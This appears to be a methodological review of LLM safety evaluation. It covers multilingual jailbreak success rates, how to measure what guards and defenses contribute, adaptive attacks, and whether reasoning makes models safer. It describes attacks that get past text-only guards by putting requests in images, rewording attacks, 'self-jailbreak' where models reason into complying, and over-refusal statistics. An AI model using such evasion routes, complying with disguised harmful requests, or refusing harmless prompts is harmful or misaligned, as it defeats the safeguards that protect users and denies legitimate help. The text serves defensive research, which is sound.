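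Marx and Dunaiski call translation quality the critical factor because attacks succeeded in 59.8 percent of automatically translated conversations and 75.8 percent of those that native speakers conducted. But the speakers also adapted their messages to the model's replies, and the success rate in English rose by 15 points without any translation, so the difference may not be due to translation quality alone.

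### A design that would support the claim

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating language from what usually changes with it. Native Korean speakers translated 1,235 harmful tasks, each with a harmless counterpart. The 670 tasks that mention particular places or institutions have four versions, which combine English or Korean text with an American or South Korean setting. These adapted versions were translated back into English to check their meaning.

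Across 14 models, switching from English to Korean lowered the average harm score by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, while switching to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. But the attacks had been refined on models such as GPT and Claude, mostly in English. When Lee, Maurya and colleagues reduced them to direct requests, the average gap in compliance shrank to 0.9 points. Compliance in Korean was still 4.5 points lower for closed models, but it was 6.0 points higher for open models. The direct requests were scored on a different measure, so the sizes are not strictly comparable, but the reversal for open models suggests that Korean had weakened the attacks without making those models safer.

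A stronger design would also include prompts that people originally wrote in the other language. Suppose English speakers and Bengali speakers each write harmful requests, and translators put every request into the other language. The invented compliance rates might be:

| | Tested in English | Tested in Bengali | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in English | 10% | 18% | +8 |
| Written in Bengali | 14% | 16% | +2 |

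Let L be the effect of using Bengali instead of English, and T the effect of being a translation. For requests written in English, the Bengali version is the translation, so the difference is L + T = 8. For requests written in Bengali, the English version is the translation, so the difference is L − T = 2. Language therefore adds 5 points and translation adds 3. With only English originals, researchers would have attributed all 8 points to language. The calculation assumes that translation has the same effect in both directions and that L is the same for both sets of requests. Back-translation reviewed by a native speaker can identify prompts whose meaning has changed. Using several translators would show whether the result depends on one person's wording.

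Each harmful prompt also needs a matched harmless one to measure over-refusal. In the Korean study, some models refused harmless prompts up to twice as often in Korean. Neuwinger and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B complied with only 0.4 percent of translated harmful prompts but refused 32 percent of the harmless ones. People should check the harmless prompts too, because human reviewers agreed with 91 percent of that study's "harmful" labels but only 65 percent of its "harmless" ones. The true rate of over-refusal may therefore be lower.

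Native speakers should validate the judge in each language. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), the attack success rates from a model judge and human annotators differed by 5 points in Hindi, 7 in Marathi and 8 in Bengali. With 100 responses per language, these differences are too imprecise to show that the judge is worse in Bengali, but they are large enough that the judge could produce a gap of a few points between languages.

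Even this design would not show that a lack of safety training caused the remaining gap. That requires training two copies of the same model, one with safety examples in Bengali and one without, and comparing them on new prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues ran similar training experiments with their multilingual data and report that the added examples made models more resistant to attacks in languages other than English and reduced over-refusal.

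## Comparing defenses: what the defense itself contributed

In a system with a safety filter, either the filter can block a harmful request or the model behind the filter can decline to help. Published results usually credit the defense with both kinds of refusal.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted the defense's blocks separately from the model's own refusals. They mainly studied guards, which are classifiers that read each prompt before the model does and either block it or pass it on unchanged. A blocked prompt gets a fixed refusal message, so a tester can count blocks by searching the stored responses for that message. A judge then identifies the model's own refusals among the other responses. Neither step requires new queries to the model.

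### Three numbers for one guard

The table shows results for WildGuard, an open guard that reads only text. Zhang and colleagues put it in front of two open models that accept images, Pixtral 12B and InternVL3 8B, and sent 100 harmful requests either as text or as an image.

| | Attack success, no guard | Attack success, guard | Change (points) | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral, text | 45% | 0% | −45 | 100% |
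| InternVL3, text | 5% | 0% | −5 | 100% |
| Pixtral, image | 60% | 59% | −1 | 0% |
| InternVL3, image | 8% | 7% | −1 | 0% |

The attack success rate with the guard measures the safety of the whole system. The difference between that rate and the rate for the same system without the guard estimates the guard's causal effect. The guard's share of refusals measures how much of the refusing was done by the guard rather than the model. In the last row, the guard blocked nothing and InternVL3 refused 91 of the 100 requests by itself, so the 7 percent attack success rate can't be credited to the guard. The guard also let every prompt through in the image rows, so the one-point changes there must be variation between runs.

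The share of refusals is not a causal effect because it ignores what the model would have done with the blocked prompts. Let B be 1 if the guard blocks a prompt, and let Y(0) be 1 if the model would comply without the guard. The guard changes the outcome only when both are 1, so

effect on attack success = −P(B = 1 and Y(0) = 1),

while

share of refusals = P(B = 1) / [P(B = 1) + P(B = 0 and the model refuses)].

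On InternVL3, WildGuard blocked all 100 text requests, but the model would have complied with only five of them. The number of blocks is therefore an upper limit on the number of harmful responses the guard prevented.

If harmful requests or attacks rarely succeed without a defense, the defense has almost nothing to prevent. A third model, Qwen3-VL 8B, complied with 3 percent of the text requests without a guard. A perfect guard could lower that by only 3 points, and with 100 prompts, three changes in the same direction give a McNemar p-value of 0.25. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection defenses, describes an attack that succeeded 0.3 percent of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense. Even a defense that did nothing would appear to block almost every attack in that test. A stronger attack or a less cautious model would reveal more about what a defense contributes, although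 a benefit measured on a less cautious model may not carry over to Claude.

### What the guard could read

The title of Zhang and colleagues' paper refers to WildGuard's share of refusals in three settings that use the same two models and the same underlying requests.

| What the guard received | Blocks by the guard | Refusals by the model | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful text, because the request was in an image | 0 | all | 0% |
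| The disguised text that the attacker sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The last setting can easily occur in a test, where the software stores both versions of the request, but not in real use, where the guard never receives the version the attacker has hidden. The image requests were not disguised, so the 0 percent setting differs from the others in more than the guard's input. The comparison between 41–45 and 99 percent is cleaner because the model received the same disguised text in both settings.

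The guard's causal effect also depended on which text it was given. WildGuard lowered attack success by 38 to 59 points when it was given the original requests, but by 9 to 20 points when it was given what the attacker sent. In the latter, realistic setting, it blocked 116 prompts across the four combinations of model and disguise, and there were 59 fewer harmful responses than without it. About half of the blocks therefore prevented a harmful response. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment, WildGuard blocked 115 prompts and there were 76 fewer harmful responses.

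Another defense, ECSO, lost nearly all of its apparent benefit when it could read only what the attacker sent. ECSO asks the model whether its first answer is harmful and, if so, has it write a new one. It does this only when the prompt includes an image, so Zhang and colleagues sent disguised requests with and without an unrelated image. Without a defense, the image made little difference. When ECSO read the original requests, the image lowered attack success on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by 63 points. When it read only what the attacker sent, the drop was 3 points and not significant.

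They had collected those two results on different days. When they collected both together in a rerun, the realistic drop was 11 points, which was still not significant. The two ways of testing still differed by 23 to 49 points across four combinations of model and attack.

Zhang and colleagues had predicted that seeing the original request would mainly help ECSO recognize harm. They tested this on Pixtral and InternVL3 by giving the original request to one step of the defense at a time. Giving it to the step that judges the first answer had no significant effect, but giving it to the step that writes the new answer lowered attack success by 18 and 26 points in the two cases where the full effect was large. The improvement came from the model answering an undisguised request, which is easier to refuse, and not from ECSO getting better at detecting disguised ones.

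This choice does not affect every defense. A defense that paraphrases the prompt before the model answers cut one disguise's success rate on InternVL3 from 57 percent to 2 or 3 percent in both settings. It always paraphrased the attacker's text, and the original request went only to a later step that chose among finished answers.

The mistake is easy to make because test software may store only one version of each prompt, or store both without labeling which one the attacker sent. Zhang and colleagues found that a widely used benchmark stores both without this label. They checked four other sets of published code and found no published results inflated by the mistake, so their own ECSO figures are the only known example.

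### Refusing everything

A filter that blocks every prompt would score perfectly on all three numbers. Any good safety score could therefore reflect over-refusal, where the defense makes the system refuse more prompts of every kind instead of recognizing harmful ones.

Over-refusal, like attack success, needs to be compared with an undefended baseline. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, three Gemini models refused 74 to 100 percent of harmless requests under the setup with the lowest attack success rates, which combined safety instructions with an unrelated image. But the instructions did not cause all of those refusals. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 20 percent of harmless requests with no image or defense, 79 percent with the image alone and 93 percent with both. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 12, 21 and 74 percent.

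Youden's J, applied to the guard instead of the judge, is a simple measure that accounts for over-refusal. It is the share of harmful prompts the guard blocks minus the share of harmless prompts it blocks. A guard that blocks everything scores zero. The table gives results for 100 harmful and 100 harmless text prompts.

| | Harmful blocked | Borderline harmless blocked | Ordinary harmless blocked | J, borderline | J, ordinary |
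|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100% | 78% | 13% | 22 | 87 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81% | 10% | 1% | 71 | 80 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 99% | 76% | 14% | 23 | 85 |

The choice of harmless prompts can decide which guard looks best. WildGuard has a small lead that could be due to chance on ordinary prompts, but it is far behind Llama Guard on borderline ones, which sound dangerous but are not. When requests are sent as images, both guards block nothing, so their J is zero. GuardReasoner-VL, which reads both text and images, did about as well on images as on text.

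J weights the two error rates equally, although most systems receive far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful. At the rates for ordinary prompts, WildGuard would block all 100 harmful requests and about 13,000 harmless ones. Llama Guard would block 81 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. Many operators would prefer Llama Guard despite its lower J.

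A tester can avoid choosing weights by comparing guards at the same benign refusal rate. Most guards give each prompt a score and block those above a threshold. The tester adjusts each threshold until every guard blocks, say, 1 percent of the same harmless prompts, then compares how many harmful prompts they block. Suppose guard A blocks 90 percent of harmful prompts and 10 percent of harmless ones, while guard B blocks 75 percent and 1 percent. If A blocks only 60 percent of harmful prompts when its threshold is raised to match B's 1 percent, B is the better guard at that refusal rate.

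Guards with the same false-alarm rate on one set of harmless prompts may have different rates on another. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set every monitor to flag 1 percent of 10,000 real user messages, but the same thresholds flagged 2.0 to 3.6 percent of messages from a second source. The shift was larger in *Beyond AUROC* (2026), where a detector set to a 5 percent false-alarm rate on curated prompts had a rate of 12 to 27 percent on real users' prompts, depending on the model. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defenses that add text to the prompt, one of them a safety reminder. With either defense, models refused fewer than 1 percent of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions. On the borderline prompts in XSTest, the reminder raised the refusal rate by 8 percentage points and the other defense raised it by 16.

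Some guards are also hard to adjust. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard that reasons before giving a verdict, and 99.8 percent of its scores were effectively zero or one. With so few scores in between, limiting false alarms to 1 percent left it with about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

The most relevant harmless prompts are those the system will receive in use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured over-refusal for Anthropic's filters on 5,000 real conversations and found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

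### Attacks that are older than the defense

Tests of a defense often use attacks fixed before it existed. These tests overstate its protection because a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each defense with the most successful adaptive attack, meaning one revised in response to earlier results. On a small Qwen3 model, the average success rate was 21.7 percent for the fixed attacks and 41.8 percent for the adaptive ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defenses. Some of the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks may come from the repeated attempts that adapting requires. Adaptive attacks may also work better on the undefended system, so a fair estimate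 of the defense's effect requires adapting the attack separately to the defended and undefended systems, with the same budget for each.

### CASCADE: fifteen defenses under one set of rules

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defenses, alone and in combination, against attacks chosen from a set of 19. They followed five rules:

1. Every attacker has the same access and can only send single prompts and read the replies.
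2. Attacks of the same kind get the same number of calls to the model, between 5 and 80 per goal.
3. Defenses qualify by how well the model still answers ordinary questions, and only the best-ranked ones face the attacks.
4. Each attack keeps the same budget with and without a defense.
5. The final recommendations weigh attack success against answer quality, memory and delay.

Within each experiment, Luo and Han also used the same harmful goals and the same judge, and they counted a goal as a success if any attempt within the budget worked. Together, these choices remove differences between defense papers in attacker access, number of attempts, prompts, judge and definition of attack success, but they do not equalize how often the defended models refuse benign requests.

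For their main results, Luo and Han measured the percentage by which a defense cut each attack's success rate, averaged over five attacks and two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. WildGuard, applied to the prompts, was the best single defense and cut success rates by 80 percent. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a very small classifier, cut them by 54 percent, and a safety reminder cut them by 18 percent. Talokar and colleagues, however, had found a system prompt more effective than Prompt Guard. The mix of attacks may explain the difference. Prompt Guard 2 completely stopped two of Luo and Han's five attacks but did nothing against one that uses a language model to reword requests.

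How much a defense contributes also depends on which defenses are already in place. The reminder alone reduced attack success by 18 percent. Adding it to a pair of input guards increased their reduction from 82.3 to 85.6 percent, and adding it to a pair of output guards, which check responses, left their reduction at 83.7 percent. A study of a layered defense should therefore also test each layer separately. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) did this and found that an output filter alone prevented every leak of secret information in 15,000 attacks, while a combination of defenses without the filter did not.

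Luo and Han recommended three combinations and tested them on two newer models with 200 harmful goals from another benchmark. The table shows the average reduction in attack success and, in brackets, the share of 250 harmless XSTest prompts that the system refused. Neither model refused any of these prompts without a defense.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Input guards, reminder and output guards | 100.0% (7.6%) | 96.3% (8.0%) |
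| Input guards and output guards | 92.3% (8.0%) | 96.1% (7.2%) |
| Two small input guards | 90.4% (1.2%) | 84.8% (1.2%) |

The small guards cut attack success less, but they also refused far fewer harmless prompts. To find out which combination better distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, Luo and Han would have to adjust the combinations to refuse harmless prompts at the same rate.

The average cut can also hide a serious weakness. On GPT-5.4-mini, the average was 92.3 percent for the input and output guards and 90.4 percent for the small guards. Yet the rewording attack still succeeded on 21.5 percent of goals with the small guards, while no attack succeeded on more than 1 percent with the input and output guards. The averages are close partly because one attack succeeded on only four goals, or 2 percent, at baseline. The input and output guards stopped it on three of them, a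 cut of 75 percent. Stopping it on the fourth would have raised their average from 92.3 to 97.3 percent.

Differences in judge error are a smaller concern. The judge agreed with human labels on 90 percent of responses from defended systems and 82 percent from undefended ones. Judging by the sample sizes these percentages imply, the undefended group appears to have included four experiments that Luo and Han picked because the automated labels looked doubtful, which would make the judge seem less accurate on that group. An error of this size could change the order of two similar defenses, but it could not produce the drop from 96 percent to zero for one attack on Gemini.

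Luo and Han chose the five attacks because they succeeded on undefended models, so the defenses may reduce attack success less against attackers who adapt to them. They also left out the most advanced commercial models, because attacks almost never succeeded on them in pilot runs. CASCADE therefore cannot show how much these defenses would add to the models that are already hardest to attack.

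## Comparing reasoning settings: does thinking first make a model safer?

Reasoning before answering gives a model more opportunity to identify a request as harmful, but also to produce a justification for helping. Researchers have used four kinds of comparison to try to learn which effect is larger. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| What the study compares | What it holds fixed | What else may differ |
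|---|---|---|
| Different models, some of which reason | The prompts | Developer, size, training, release date, outside filters |
| Reasoning and direct-answer versions of one model | The base model as well | Later training data and objectives |
| One set of weights with reasoning on or off | All of the training | Habits the model learned for each mode |
| One model at several effort levels | All of the training, and usually the presence of reasoning | How the provider implements each level |

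*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) shows how little the first kind of comparison can establish. The researchers sent 1,200 harmful prompts from AILuminate, a public benchmark, to nine models. Two small reasoning models gave harmful answers about 55 percent of the time, compared with 11 to 22 percent for three small models that answer directly. But GPT-5.5 and two Claude models, which also reason, had the lowest rates, at 2.5 to 4.3 percent.

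The same study compared two versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. The Think version gave harmful answers to 15.3 percent of the AILuminate prompts and the Instruct version to 9.8 percent. However, the Instruct version's rate had risen from 4.8 to 9.8 percent between the first and last stages of its training, so training can produce a gap of about this size without any reasoning. Think also had a length limit of 12,000 tokens, compared with 1,024 for Instruct. Talokar and colleagues' comparison of two versions of Qwen3-Next has the same weakness. Their test of GPT-5.1 at three effort levels used the strongest kind of comparison, but the differences between medium and high effort were too small to interpret.

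Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from turning reasoning on and off in a model without changing its weights, usually in one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which have a built-in setting for this.

### Three studies of Qwen3

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, found more harmful answers with thinking on at all three model sizes they tested. The rate rose from 35.4 to 41.4 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model (8B), from 32.3 to 35.6 percent at 14B and from 30.9 to 41.5 percent at 32B. They gave no confidence intervals. With 2,000 prompts, an unpaired calculation gives each difference a margin of error of about 3 points, so the rises at 8B and 32B are clear and the one at 14B is borderline.

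Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, found that the effect of thinking varied with model size. Thinking made the 0.6B model riskier and the middle sizes safer, with more refusals and less usable harmful advice. At 235B, the largest size, it again made answers riskier.

Latif and colleagues found that the percentage of prompts with harmful answers rose at all four model sizes they tested. The table shows this percentage, followed by three versions of the change in percentage points.

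| | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change | Change, only prompts answered in both modes | Change, counting harmful reasoning too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1 | 52.8 | +5.7 | +6.2 | +10.0 |
| 1.7B | 31.7 | 40.8 | +9.1 | +9.2 | +13.4 |
| 4B | 16.4 | 18.9 | +2.5 | +3.2 | +6.5 |
| 8B | 18.3 | 20.0 | +1.7 | +1.7 | +5.2 |

The three studies differ in almost everything except the family of models:

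| | Prompts | Judge and outcome | Token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | 2,000 from WildJailbreak, a set that includes disguised requests | Llama Guard 3: is the answer harmful? | 16,384 in their main safety tests |
| Gao and colleagues | 1,128, balanced across six topics and three levels of severity | GPT-4o: risk and feasibility, each from 0 to 3. A list of phrases identifies refusals | The models' recommended settings |
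| Latif and colleagues | 1,636 from AILuminate and SORRY-Bench | Claude Haiku 4.5: is the answer harmful? | 12,000 |

The studies may disagree about mid-sized models partly because they measure different outcomes. Mao and colleagues examined harmful responses in which the model had recognized the danger while reasoning. In more than 55 percent of them, the model answered anyway and relied on a warning to make the answer acceptable. SafeRBench's risk scale treats warnings as a mitigating factor, giving 1 to sensitive content with disclaimers and 2 to potentially harmful ideas without adequate ones. If thinking leads a model to add warnings, its average risk score could fall even if a yes-or-no judge marks as many or more of its answers as harmful.

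SafeRBench's feasibility score is also an imperfect measure of harm. In one published example, Qwen3-32B declined to help a user manipulate a friend's girlfriend and recommended open communication instead, but the answer scored 3, the maximum, for feasibility and 0 for risk. Neither scoring problem explains why explicit refusals increased at the middle sizes, so the difference in prompts may matter too. Researchers could separate these explanations by having each study's judge score the other studies' stored answers.

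The reversal at the top of SafeRBench's size range depends on a single model, Qwen3-235B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it differs from most of the smaller models in design as well as size. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that thinking becomes harmful above some model size.

### Missing answers and numerical precision

Reasoning can use up the token limit, so the thinking setting affects whether a prompt gets an answer. An analyst who keeps only answered prompts is therefore selecting on something the setting changed.

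In Latif and colleagues' study, this selection removed unusually risky prompts. Across the four model sizes, 82 prompts received an answer with thinking off but not with thinking on. The published counts imply that about 44 of those 82 answers were harmful, while the models' overall rates would predict about 24. At 4B, leaving out such prompts lowers the rate of harmful answers with thinking off from 16.4 to 15.8 percent, so the estimated effect of thinking grows from 2.5 to 3.2 points.

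More than 98 percent of prompts received an answer with thinking on, so the missing answers cannot reverse these results. At 4B, the rise would be 2.2 points if all the missing answers were safe and 4.1 points if all were harmful.

The ten missing answers matter more for the significance of the 8B result. Latif and colleagues report p = 0.0535 from McNemar's test on the 1,626 prompts answered in both modes. Their figures imply that about 112 verdicts changed to harmful with thinking on and 84 changed to safe. Counting the missing answers as safe would raise the p-value to about 0.08, and counting them as harmful would lower it to about 0.01. The bootstrap interval for the effect, 0.1 to 3.4 points, is more informative than whether the p-value is below 0.05. Within that interval, the effect could be almost zero or about as large as the 4B estimate.

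When many answers are missing, the choice of denominator can determine which model looks safer. VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-3B, gave a final answer to only 765 of the 1,200 AILuminate prompts, and 140 of those answers were harmful. That is 18.3 percent of its answers but 11.7 percent of the prompts. The direct-answer version of Qwen2.5-3B had a harmful rate of 15.5 percent, so VibeThinker looks more harmful if the denominator is its answers and less harmful if it is all the prompts. Running out of tokens is not a refusal, since a user with a higher token limit might have received the missing answers.

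Numerical precision also varied with model size. Latif and colleagues ran the 0.6B and 1.7B models with 16-bit weights but compressed the weights of the 4B and 8B models to 4 bits to save memory. The effect of thinking drops from 9.1 to 2.5 points between 1.7B and 4B, where the precision changes, so the drop could come from size, compression or both. The comparison within each size is still fair because both modes used the same weights, but the results for the compressed models might not hold for uncompressed ones.

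The size trend also depends on the judge. SORRY-Bench's own judge measures how often a model fulfills a harmful request. By that measure, thinking raised the rate by about 22 points at 1.7B, 4B and 8B, with no sign of a smaller effect in larger models.

### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

A model can write out harmful instructions while reasoning and then refuse in its final answer. Latif and colleagues therefore report a second measure, which counts a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer is harmful. By this measure, thinking raised the unsafe rate at 8B by 5.2 points instead of 1.7. On about 3.6 percent of prompts, the reasoning was harmful but the answer was safe or missing.

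The two measures estimate different quantities. The answer-only rate suits a service that hides the reasoning from its users, while the combined rate suits a downloaded model, whose user can read everything it writes. A study that reports only the combined rate may find that thinking makes a model less safe even if its final answers are as safe as they were without thinking.

For the combined rate, the judge also assesses two texts per response with thinking on and only one with it off. If the judge wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless texts, independently each time, it will flag a harmless response about 4 percent of the time with thinking on and 2 percent with it off. This could account for a good part of the 3.6 percent. The judge could also have made the opposite error and missed harm in the middle of long texts, because it read only their first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters.

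SORRY-Bench's judge may have been affected in a similar way. When Latif and colleagues tested reworded prompts, the judge read the reasoning as well as the answer for most types of rewording. If it did the same with the original prompts, some of the 22-point rise on SORRY-Bench comes from the reasoning and not the answers.

### Better decisions or fewer refusals

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether thinking helps a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which the comparisons above do not show. They used 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones that sound dangerous. They drew 32 responses per prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off, and used four classifiers to decide whether each response was a refusal. In the fewer than 1 percent of responses where reasoning reached 16,384 tokens, they ended it and had the model answer,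 so no answers were missing.

Thinking changed the majority verdict on 3 to 30 percent of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more often with both harmful and harmless requests, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse both more often. No model improved on both sets, even under looser criteria for improvement.

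This resembles moving a guard's threshold, which trades attack success against over-refusal. For Qwen3-8B, the result agrees with Mao and colleagues and Latif and colleagues, who found an increase in harmful answers at that size, but not with SafeRBench, which found that thinking made the middle sizes safer. The model also refused fewer harmless requests. Whether that trade makes the model worse depends on how many harmful and harmless requests it will receive.

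The results for Olmo and Phi are harder to apply than those for Qwen3, where users choose whether to turn reasoning on. Developers trained these versions of Olmo and Phi to reason before answering, so making them answer without reasoning probably tests them under conditions unlike their training.

### Whether the reasoning changes the decision

Mao and colleagues interpret many failures as "self-jailbreak", in which a model identifies a request as harmful but then reasons its way to complying. They attribute nearly 80 percent of the unsafe responses they analyzed to this pattern, and 93.7 percent of those from DeepSeek-R1.

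These percentages describe only the failures, so they can be high even if recognizing harm makes the model less likely to comply. Suppose a model recognizes the harm in 90 of 100 harmful requests and complies with 27 of those 90. It fails to recognize the harm in the other ten and complies with nine. Self-jailbreak accounts for 27 of the 36 failures, or 75 percent, although the model complies with 30 percent of the requests it recognizes as harmful and 90 percent of those it does not. The percentages also do not show whether the model would have complied without reasoning.

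To find when the outcome is settled, Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal, using the model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning. Its accuracy, averaged over refusals and compliant answers, was 76 to 88 percent. A classifier given only the first word did little better than chance.

Being able to predict an outcome early does not mean that the later steps are idle. A teacher may be able to predict which students will solve a problem, but the students still need to do the working. More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Ri and colleagues cut each reasoning trace short at several points and drew eight final answers from each shortened version. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, then

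4q(1 − q)

is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. After the first 20 percent of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2 for every model, which is roughly what a split of 95 to 5 would give. The opening of the reasoning therefore nearly fixes the outcome. This does not show that the opening itself has no influence, since a different opening might have led to a different answer.

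Ri and colleagues also examined places where the reasoning changed direction, for example from planning to refuse to planning to help. Only 15 to 34 percent of traces contained such a change. They cut the reasoning off just before and just after each change, sampled 100 answers from each point, and compared the refusal rates. Between 71 and 92 percent of the changes made no statistically significant difference, and about three quarters of the changes occurred when at least 95 percent of answers already had the same outcome, whether refusal or help.

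Some of the changes without a significant effect may still have had a small one, because with 100 answers on each side, a shift in the refusal rate from 50 to 60 percent would not be significant. But the result is still a reason to be cautious about self-jailbreak, because Ri and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B partly on prompts from WildJailbreak, the dataset that Mao and colleagues used. When the model appears to talk itself into helping, the outcome may often be settled already.

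Thinking may still have a real effect on some prompts. Turning it on may change how the model begins its response, and most of the effect may come from that beginning.

### Why longer reasoning may accompany failure

Researchers sometimes compare how long a model reasons before harmful answers and before refusals. Reasoning length is a mediator when a study compares thinking on with thinking off, because the setting changes the length and the length may change the answer. But researchers did not assign the length, so a link between length and harmful answers may have explanations other than an effect of length.

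The prompt can affect both the length of the reasoning and the outcome. A cleverly disguised request may take longer to analyze and also be more likely to succeed. The outcome can also determine the length of the reasoning. Suppose a model settles on its answer in the first few words of its reasoning, then spends 100 tokens explaining a refusal or 900 planning a harmful answer. The reasoning before harmful answers will be nine times as long as the reasoning before refusals, but shortening it would not prevent any harmful answers. This explanation is plausible because Ri and colleagues found evidence that outcomes are settled early.

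A comparison across models is no better. Gao and colleagues found that models with longer, denser responses tended to give less risky answers, with a rank correlation of −0.53 across 19 models. They measured this "response complexity" as the square root of the number of tokens multiplied by the average sentence length. Recalculating from their published scores gives only about −0.3 among the eight Qwen3 models and −0.2 among the seven DeepSeek-R1 models, so much of the overall correlation comes from differences between families, which also differ in training. SafeRBench's overall safety score treats higher response complexity as safer, so it is unsuitable for testing whether longer reasoning is safer.

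Latif and colleagues' attempts to make VibeThinker-3B safer provide a little evidence against the idea that shorter responses are safer in themselves. They used two training methods that were identical except that one kept the weights closer to their starting values. Both methods shortened responses by about a quarter. The one that kept the weights closer lowered the unsafe rate from 15.4 to 9.9 percent, while the other lowered it to 13.8 percent, a change that could be due to chance. They trained only one model with each method, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

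To test the effect of reasoning length directly, a researcher has to set it, for example by running every prompt at several effort levels in random order. The analysis should compare the assigned levels, not the resulting lengths, because grouping responses by actual length would bring back the same confounding. Ri and colleagues intervened on length by forcing models to continue reasoning past the point where they would have stopped. The extra reasoning did not make the outcomes less settled. This is evidence that adding reasoning at the end does not help, but a model that plans from the start to reason for longer might still decide differently.
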